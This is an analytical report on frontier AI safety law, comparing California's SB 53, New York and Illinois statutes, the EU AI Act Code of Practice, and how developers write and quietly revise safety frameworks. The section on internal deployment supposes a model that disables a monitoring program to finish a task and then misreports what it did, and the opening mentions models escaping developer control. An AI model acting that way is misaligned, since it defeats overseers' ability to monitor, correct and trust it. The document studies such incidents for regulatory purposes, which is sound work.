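The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law does not cover harms such as the unfair rejection of job applicants, however many people are affected.

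A large developer must first publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The legislature's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says in its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

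The developer must then follow its own framework. If it promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, it breaks California law by releasing a model after one week, even though no legislator chose that period. A competitor that promised no outside testing can release its model without any.

Frontier developers must also issue a transparency report no later than the release of each new model or substantially modified version of an old one. Every report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and of the other steps they took to follow the framework. Developers can put all this in a system card. The attorney general can compare the report with the framework, although the developer writes both.

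A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No agency has to approve the change, and the statute does not define "material" or set a test for a good justification. The 30-day window may also let a developer act on a change before disclosing it. Suppose a developer promises four weeks of outside testing in its framework. On 1 March it cuts this to one week, on 8 March it releases a model, and on 31 March it publishes the revised framework with a paragraph of explanation. On a plain reading it has met the deadline, although anyone who looked up the framework in the three weeks after the release would have found the old promise. The text would also allow the attorney general to argue that an unpublished revision does not count and that a developer must comply with the framework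 it has published.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, omits a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited false statement. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The attorney general does not have to prove that anybody was hurt, which makes such a case much easier than an ordinary claim for damages. But it is unclear how to count violations. Five releases without a promised test could be five violations or a single failure to run the testing programme. Smaller frontier developers also have some duties, such as publishing basic model reports and reporting incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

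The attorney general would often need an insider's help to discover a breach, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company skipped. SB 53 therefore protects employees who report violations. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and amendments removed contractors. An engineer on another team who noticed a missing test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

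### What New York and Illinois change

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's financial regulator, to run the scheme. Large developers must register with this office, name their significant owners and share its costs. The office can make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. California has no equivalent. Its Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports but has no general power to tell developers what a framework should contain.

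New York also seems to be preparing to enforce its law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit on 17 November and that registration was already open.

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The act follows California's wording on frameworks and adds annual independent audits from 2028. It also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier for researchers to compare.

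A company is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state, so the strictest state's wording may determine what it publishes everywhere. For now, the strictest wording is New York's "in detail".

### The European code

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Its threshold of 10^25 training operations is a tenth of the American one, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice gives detailed instructions for meeting these duties, and applies to companies that sign it.

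A signatory must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. CSIS concluded that the European rules cover a wider range of models and risks than those of any American state.

For each risk, the signatory's framework must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The framework must also explain how the company decides that a risk is acceptable, estimate when its models will reach later tiers and state who is responsible for each task. The company still chooses the tiers and decides what is acceptable, so this remains management-based regulation. But the Code is closer to the American chemical-accident rule, which lists required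 contents, than to the Massachusetts law, which required little of firms beyond a good-faith plan.

The documents also go to different readers. A signatory must give its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. The same applies to updates, which must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. Before putting a model on the market, the company normally sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in which that conclusion would no longer hold. A Californian transparency report only has to summarise the assessments and their results.

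The public may see less under the European system, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. In California, anyone can read a large developer's framework, apart from redactions, but no official routinely receives a fuller version. The EU's system is better for checking technical claims if the AI Office has enough competent staff to read what it receives. California's lets journalists, researchers and competitors look for problems, but gives them less information.

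A developer with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could face an EU fine of up to $300 million. California's attorney general would need to prove 300 violations and win the maximum penalty for each to reach the same sum.

### High-risk systems and self-assessment

Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, by contrast, the legislature decides much of what the rules require, and the company usually checks its own compliance. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has one of the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing.

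A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, needs a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for building and monitoring its products. Article 17 lists thirteen matters that the system must cover, including testing, data management, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The company must also prepare technical documentation, a file describing the particular product's purpose, design, training data, test results and limitations.

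The company then assesses its own conformity. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to see whether the product meets the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and later monitoring match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No outsider has to approve the product before sale, but the company must keep the documentation for ten years, and an authority can demand it later.

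Some systems need more outside involvement. A company selling a biometric system, such as facial recognition, may have to use an independent assessor if it has not fully applied the relevant standards. AI in a regulated product generally goes through that product's existing approval procedure.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's 2026 amendments moved the date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A major reason was that the technical standards were late. The ranking company can therefore sell its software for another year without the file.

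### What a company gains by following a recognised document

European companies will have a strong incentive to use those harmonised standards once they are ready. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has officially published a standard's reference, a company that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. The authorities must then treat the company as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. The presumption applies only to those requirements, so the ranking company could follow a standard on quality management and still have to prove separately that its training data met Article 10.

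Following the Code of Practice has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act allow developers to rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available, but only the standard gives them a presumption of conformity. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing still helps in practice, because the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it must take their commitments into account when setting fines. A company that does not sign, as Meta declined to do in July 2025, must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

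American law has no general equivalent. The best-known candidate, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide, though Texas gives it some legal force. Under the state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained a similar defence, but the legislature replaced the Act in 2026 before it took effect.

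The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois offer no such defence. A large developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework, but following those standards does not excuse it from other requirements. All three laws also preserve duties under other laws, so a developer that kept every promise in its framework could still lose a negligence case, although it would presumably show the jury its compliance records.

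The states can accept compliance with federal rules in place of their own. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, and a developer that follows it then counts as meeting the state's reporting duty. In Illinois, a developer that follows a designated federal rule counts as complying with the whole Act, but the federal rule must be substantially equivalent and require independent audits. The voluntary testing programme that the White House set up in June 2026 would not qualify. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have let developers satisfy some of its requirements by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code.

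All these provisions reward a company for meeting rules that somebody else wrote or accepted. The state frontier laws mostly require a company to follow its own rules, so it matters a great deal how much the company commits to in them.

### A framework too vague to break

A large developer might publish a framework promising to "assess models for catastrophic risk where appropriate and apply proportionate mitigations", then release a powerful model without testing whether it can help someone build a biological weapon.

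California's attorney general would struggle to prove that the developer broke its framework, because the developer could say it had judged a test inappropriate. A better argument would be that the framework was never a "compliant document", because SB 53 requires an account of how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds, and this framework contains none. But the developer could fix that by adding a sentence such as "our safety team sets thresholds case by case". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses, mitigates and manages catastrophic risk. The word "whether" suggests that a company might comply by admitting that it does very little.

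If one developer promises a biological test before every release, another promises tests "where appropriate", and both skip the test, only the first is likely to face a penalty. The law therefore gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the vaguer promise, much as firms in Coglianese and Lazer's model have an incentive to avoid planning.

The duty to report on each model partly makes up for vague rules, because the developer must still summarise its risk assessments and their results when it releases the model. A report that mentioned no biological test would stand out beside a competitor's that did, and a report that falsely implied a test could violate the ban on misleading statements. The developer can therefore avoid making a promise more easily than it can hide what it did. But the embarrassment of an omission is a weak sanction, and it works only if enough people read the reports.

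New York's attorney general would be in a stronger position. It is hard to argue that "where appropriate" describes anything "in detail", and the state office could issue rules explaining what the phrase requires. California may still demand more than the text of SB 53 suggests. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces as it implements the law. But the law does not expressly empower any agency to decide how much detail is required, so an official who wanted more might have to persuade companies or test the question in court.

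The EU addresses this more directly. A signatory with this framework would fail the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. A company that had not signed would still have a duty under the AI Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whatever its framework contains. A developer that weakens its framework therefore weakens its main legal obligation in the American states, but in the EU it only weakens its evidence that it is meeting its legal duty.

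### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco finishes training a model in January, using far more compute than the 10^26 threshold. The developer does not release the model, but its researchers use it until September to write code, run experiments and help design a successor.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give several reasons why using a model internally could be riskier than releasing it publicly. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which is not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which an ordinary customer's chatbot cannot do. Regulators can learn about a public product from complaints, news stories and outside research, but they may not know that an internal model exists. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of visibility with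 nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial plans before testing begins.

SB 53 covers the San Francisco model, but several of its duties never apply. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so the developer does not have to publish a transparency report between January and September. The developer's framework must explain how it reviews assessments and mitigations when deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. As Kwon and Casper point out, the law does not define "extensively". The developer could decide that having fifty researchers run the model all day is not extensive use.

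The quarterly summaries for the Office of Emergency Services may add little, because they cover only "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that did no assessment has nothing to summarise. It might be in breach of its framework, but only if the framework promised an assessment. A company with a vague framework could use a powerful model internally for most of a year and tell the state almost nothing. Even a conscientious company sends only a summary, without the underlying test data, and the law keeps that summary confidential. Earlier versions of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public.

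Kwon and Casper also criticise the timing of the summaries. A company can continually retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools, since no customers depend on a stable version. A summary from March may describe a system that has changed considerably by April. California does not specify which changes require an update before the next scheduled summary, and it lets the developer choose a different schedule if it is reasonable. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to a different schedule, which at least gives an official a reason to ask how quickly the model is changing.

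Incident reporting applies to internal models too. Suppose the San Francisco model disables a monitoring program to finish a task and then misreports what it did. Such deception can count as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, but only if it is aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring, occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the episode meets these conditions. If it concludes that the episode was a minor fault, it files no report, and the state is unlikely to find out unless an employee discloses it. New York's shorter deadline does not change this, because the 72 hours begin only when the developer has determined, or has reason to believe, that a qualifying incident occurred.

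The other states close parts of the gap. Through registration in New York and Illinois, officials learn which companies to watch, but not what internal models those companies have. Kwon and Casper, writing in January 2026, found no independent verification mechanism in the California or New York laws. From 2028, the later Illinois law will give an outside auditor access to unredacted materials. The audit covers the whole section on frameworks, so it should include what the developer promised about internal use.

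The EU's coverage looks broader but is also uncertain. Kwon and Casper read the AI Act as covering internal systems that a company puts "into service" for its "own use". They consider the exemption for scientific research narrow because it covers only systems built and used solely for that purpose. The Act's introductory recitals also excuse some purely internal uses of ordinary models, but state that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. However, the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use "in the Union". If the San Francisco developer keeps the model away from its European staff and products, it can reasonably argue that the Act does not yet apply.

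Even a signatory to the Code might show the AI Office little before September. Kwon and Casper note that the detailed Model Report becomes due when a model goes on the market. Until then, the AI Office would mainly have the company's general framework and reports of any serious incidents. When the company releases the successor that the internal model helped to design, it will have to submit a full report on the successor.

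## What counts as a commitment: the content and revision of safety frameworks

A commitment is a statement in a safety framework that the developer does or will do something. These statements matter a great deal under the state frontier laws, and some bind much more tightly than others. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, ranks them by their verbs. "Must", "will" and plain statements of current practice, such as "we test every model before release", bind most tightly, followed by "intend", "aim" and "expect", then "may" and "consider", and finally recommendations. A developer that writes "we may consider delaying a release" can hardly break that commitment. A firm verb is not enough if the rest of the sentence is as vague as "appropriate safeguards".

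### What twelve developers wrote

The frameworks look similar in outline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that developers had published by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some arrangement for accountability, and eleven described security for model weights. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, although a dangerous model can look safe if testers don't do this.

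A count like this shows which subjects a framework covers but shows little about how much the developer promised on each. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, graded frameworks from the same twelve companies much more closely. Their 65 criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, following a proposal that three of the researchers had co-written. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

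Each criterion comes with a checklist. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. The scorers could award 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% meant that the framework left the criterion out entirely and 50% meant a decent account with important gaps. They gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The final scores are averages weighted by the team's own view of what matters most.

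Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted each criterion's best provision from among the twelve companies would have scored 51%, which Stelling and colleagues call the peer ceiling.

| | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
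| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |

Companies could most easily improve their governance, because they can copy arrangements that banks and some of their competitors already have. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything like an executive risk officer. Risk analysis is harder to improve. OpenAI's score there already equals the ceiling, so it had almost nothing to learn from its peers' documents.

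The companies were weakest in some fairly basic areas. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that it had not listed in advance. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how anyone would measure them, so readers cannot judge whether the promised safeguards are strong enough. On loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

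These grades assess only documents, so a careful company with a terse framework would score badly, and a company can score well on promises it later breaks. The criteria also reward having a process, whatever its quality, so a developer could earn high marks for thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which grades companies on more than their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The benchmark is deliberately demanding for such a young industry, and a score of 34% does not measure a developer's safety relative to industries such as aviation. The comparisons between headings are probably more informative than the overall level.

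### What has changed since

Of the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored, six have since replaced them: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. OpenAI may soon do the same. Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of the twelve frameworks. He traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers, and recorded whether each commitment stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or was new. He counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what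 had to happen after a test result.

Zhu next asked whether somebody who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn of each material change. There were three possible answers:

- **Announced.** Meta's changelog stated that its response to a "high" risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and changed this to every twelve. Its changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" but did not give the direction.
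- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. Its next version left outside testing to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

Microsoft said it made the change because of regulatory obligations. California's law and the EU's Code both require only an annual review, so Microsoft seems to have loosened a stricter voluntary promise in response to a legal minimum.

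If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number that the developer partly announced and *S* the number it left silent, then

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy when it replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0. It announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The rate of unannounced changes is 67% (58 of 86) under a strict count that includes the partly announced ones, and 31% (27 of 86) under a lenient count that excludes them.

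Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. These eight contained 392 material changes in total, with a strict rate of 64% and a lenient rate of 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of the changes in any of them.

Zhu also found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share falls to 48% if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a dropped promise to pause training counts the same as a dropped promise to publish a summary.

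The table shows what replaced the frameworks that SaferAI scored.

| Revision | SaferAI score of old version | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 34% | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 21% | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 20% | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
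| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 18% | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 16% | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Not scored | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 (July 2026) | 10% | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

The order of SaferAI's ranking could easily be wrong today. Meta's new framework contains 57 new commitments and would probably score higher than the old one. Anthropic's lead may have shrunk or vanished. Naver's additions are less certain, because the public English version of its 2024 framework is only a summary.

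Developers announced strengthenings more fully than weakenings. On the strict measure, they failed to fully announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the gap almost disappears (33% compared with 30%). This suggests that developers usually mentioned the general area of a weakening but did not say what had changed. Google DeepMind, for instance, defined a threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It later removed the multiple and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu does not accuse developers of hiding weakenings, since the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in new features.

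The study has serious limits. Zhu wrote the coding rules, settled the disputed cases and was the only human coder. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first round of coding and then carried out the reliability checks. The models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but two of them reached only about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha when coding whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore much more robust, although it is 49% if one counts whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments. Nobody has made the same measurement for safety documents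 in other industries, so it is hard to tell whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

### Why a justification differs from a list of changes

Suppose a developer replaces "we will commission two weeks of outside testing before every release" with "we will seek outside testing where useful". The justification that SB 53 requires might read, "We have made our testing more flexible because threats now change quickly." This may be true, and even a good reason, but a reader who saw only the justification would not know that the developer had dropped a guarantee. A list of changes would show the two sentences side by side and mark the new one as weaker.

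Auditors need the list as much as the public does. An auditor who has only the current framework will check the company against its current promises, including any that the company has quietly loosened.

Longer explanations do not seem to identify changes more completely. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 used more than 14,000 words and fully identified 33% of the material changes. Google DeepMind's account of its version 3.1 used 358 words and identified 52%, though it had far fewer changes to describe. Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a post in which Anthropic (2026) undertook to discuss "some of the thinking behind the changes", that is, to justify them.

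More detailed lists may help, since accounts with more separate items tended to leave less unannounced. But eight revisions are too few to be confident, and Microsoft's six items fully identified only three of its 21 changes. The most complete account is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. According to the version list on its website, Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu checked the small revision that followed version 3.0 and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the prose accounts published with it did not fully announce two of them.

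A redline also has a weakness, because it marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise. For a complete rewrite, it would probably mark nearly all of the text. Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list each material change and its direction. This seems an easy improvement, since a company that has just edited its framework should know what it changed. The changelog that the EU's Code requires may fall short, because an entry such as "we refined our safeguard requirements" might satisfy the Code.

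Readers can compare two versions themselves if they can find both, which is not always easy. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with another version 1.1 that no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable existing ones.

### What version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy changed

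Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

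Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model could automate much of AI research make a strong argument that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and publish what it finds. It hopes to meet the recommendations but will not commit to them unilaterally, which moves much of the old promise from the top of Zhu's ranking to the bottom.

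Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match those measures, delaying if necessary. Neither situation would cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

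The new version also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains, among other things, whether the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version has significant redactions. A separate roadmap sets out safety goals, which Anthropic describes as public and "not hard commitments". Outsiders may well learn more from a good Risk Report than they did from the old thresholds, but requiring a company to explain its decisions constrains it much less than requiring it to decide in a particular way.

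Anthropic's main reason is that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, gave another reason. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. Still, his point counts against the idea that firmer commitments are always better, because a company that must stop when a test gives a bad result has a strong motive to find the result ambiguous.

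Later revisions restored a little of what version 3.0 removed. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. In version 3.2, it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

Anthropic has also redefined "highly capable". In version 3.0, the term meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, sets two alternative tests. Either the company's models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation. The second test would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the pace unchanged. The two promises to delay and the duty to obtain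 an outside review all depend on this definition, so revising one paragraph changed when all three apply. Anthropic did explain this change in its changelog.

### One document for the company and one for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy "voluntary", and it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and, since May 2026, a Frontier Governance Framework, which it designates as its SB 53 framework.

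SB 53 probably binds each company only to the document it publishes under the Act. If Anthropic or OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary document, California's attorney general might have to rely on consumer law instead.

Both companies give sensible reasons for the split. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and deal with other legal obligations separately. It also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while SB 53 defines the term with specific numbers. OpenAI wants its Preparedness Framework to evolve with the science and cover practices that go beyond the law. Another reason, which neither company gives, follows from Coglianese and Lazer's model. A company fined for every failure to follow its most ambitious document would have good reason to make that document less ambitious, and a second document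 removes that incentive.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Governance Framework describe one level of biological danger in the same words. A model reaches it if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. The Preparedness Framework, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes at length, calls this the "High" threshold and requires "robust and effective safeguards" before OpenAI deploys a model that crosses it. The Governance Framework calls it Tier 2 and does not tie any particular safeguard to it. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

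If OpenAI released such a model with a weak filter, a critic could point out that the Preparedness Framework calls for robust safeguards. Under the Governance Framework, OpenAI could reply that it had judged the remaining risk acceptable. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI also decides what counts as robust. The gap is wider at the next level up, where the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, and the Governance Framework has no such rule for Tier 3.

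The legal document is broader in other ways. It covers harmful manipulation and nuclear weapons, which are not among the three categories in the Preparedness Framework. The document is OpenAI's whole framework for California but only a public summary of what the company gives the EU's AI Office, so European officials may have details that the public lacks.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security. It expected these to include independent validation of its risk assessments, an audit of whether a sample of its controls worked in practice, and tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped this passage. Zhu found its nearest equivalent in the Frontier Compliance Framework, where Anthropic states that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is firmer, because it states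 a practice rather than an expectation and California can now enforce it. But it is also much easier to satisfy, since a brief outside review that sampled no controls might be enough.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' policies, sees the two documents as a way of minimising legal commitments through a "dual-track system" of detailed voluntary promises and vague binding ones. She argues that Anthropic's compliance document defines tiers of risk without attaching binding mitigations to them, and that the company would probably pass an audit because the document's requirements are easy to meet. The Midas Project campaigns on this issue, but the comparison of OpenAI's texts largely supports her. Stelling and colleagues also chose to score Anthropic's voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive than the compliance document. The difference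 between Anthropic's documents has since narrowed, because version 3.0 of the voluntary policy removed many of its firm promises.

The split also affects who learns about revisions. OpenAI and Anthropic both promise a changelog with justifications for material updates to their compliance documents. But when Zhu looked for the first three versions of Anthropic's document, the company had withdrawn them from its portal, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

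The legal duty to justify changes probably does not apply to voluntary documents. Zhu notes that the strict rate was 60% for revisions before 2026 and 67% afterwards, so the duty coincided with no improvement. But the largest revision in the later group was Anthropic's version 3.0, which was probably exempt. OpenAI's rewrite of the Preparedness Framework would probably be exempt too, except perhaps for the appendix on deployment decisions, which the Governance Framework refers readers to for more detail.

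## What counts as compliance: the disputed cases

Even a firm commitment is of limited use if nobody can tell whether the company kept it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to find out. It scores all 16 companies that made commitments to the White House from July 2023 onwards. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats or pays bounties to people who find flaws in its systems. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

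The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if, as it reports, only three companies met two of the three indicators and none met all three.)

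These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company got a point only if the researchers found published material from the company showing that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Yet only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company with excellent security would score zero on security if it published nothing about it, and some companies have good reason not to.

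The method could also overstate compliance. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. Fourteen got full marks for watermarking, in many cases because they made no audio or images to watermark. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse material. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and attribute many of them to the vagueness of the commitments. The 53% is best read as the share of indicators for which the average company had published some evidence by the end of 2024, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

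Individual cases reveal more about conduct, because a critic can compare a specific promise with a specific act. Most of the accusations below come from the Midas Project, a campaigning group, and no court has ruled on any of them. They differ in what is disputed. Sometimes the company and its critics interpret the same promise differently. Sometimes an assessment is missing from the public record, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company carried it out. Occasionally the promise is clear and the company seems to have broken it. Other cases involve a serious incident that no enforceable promise or duty covers.

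### Ambiguity: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card described it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, though the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

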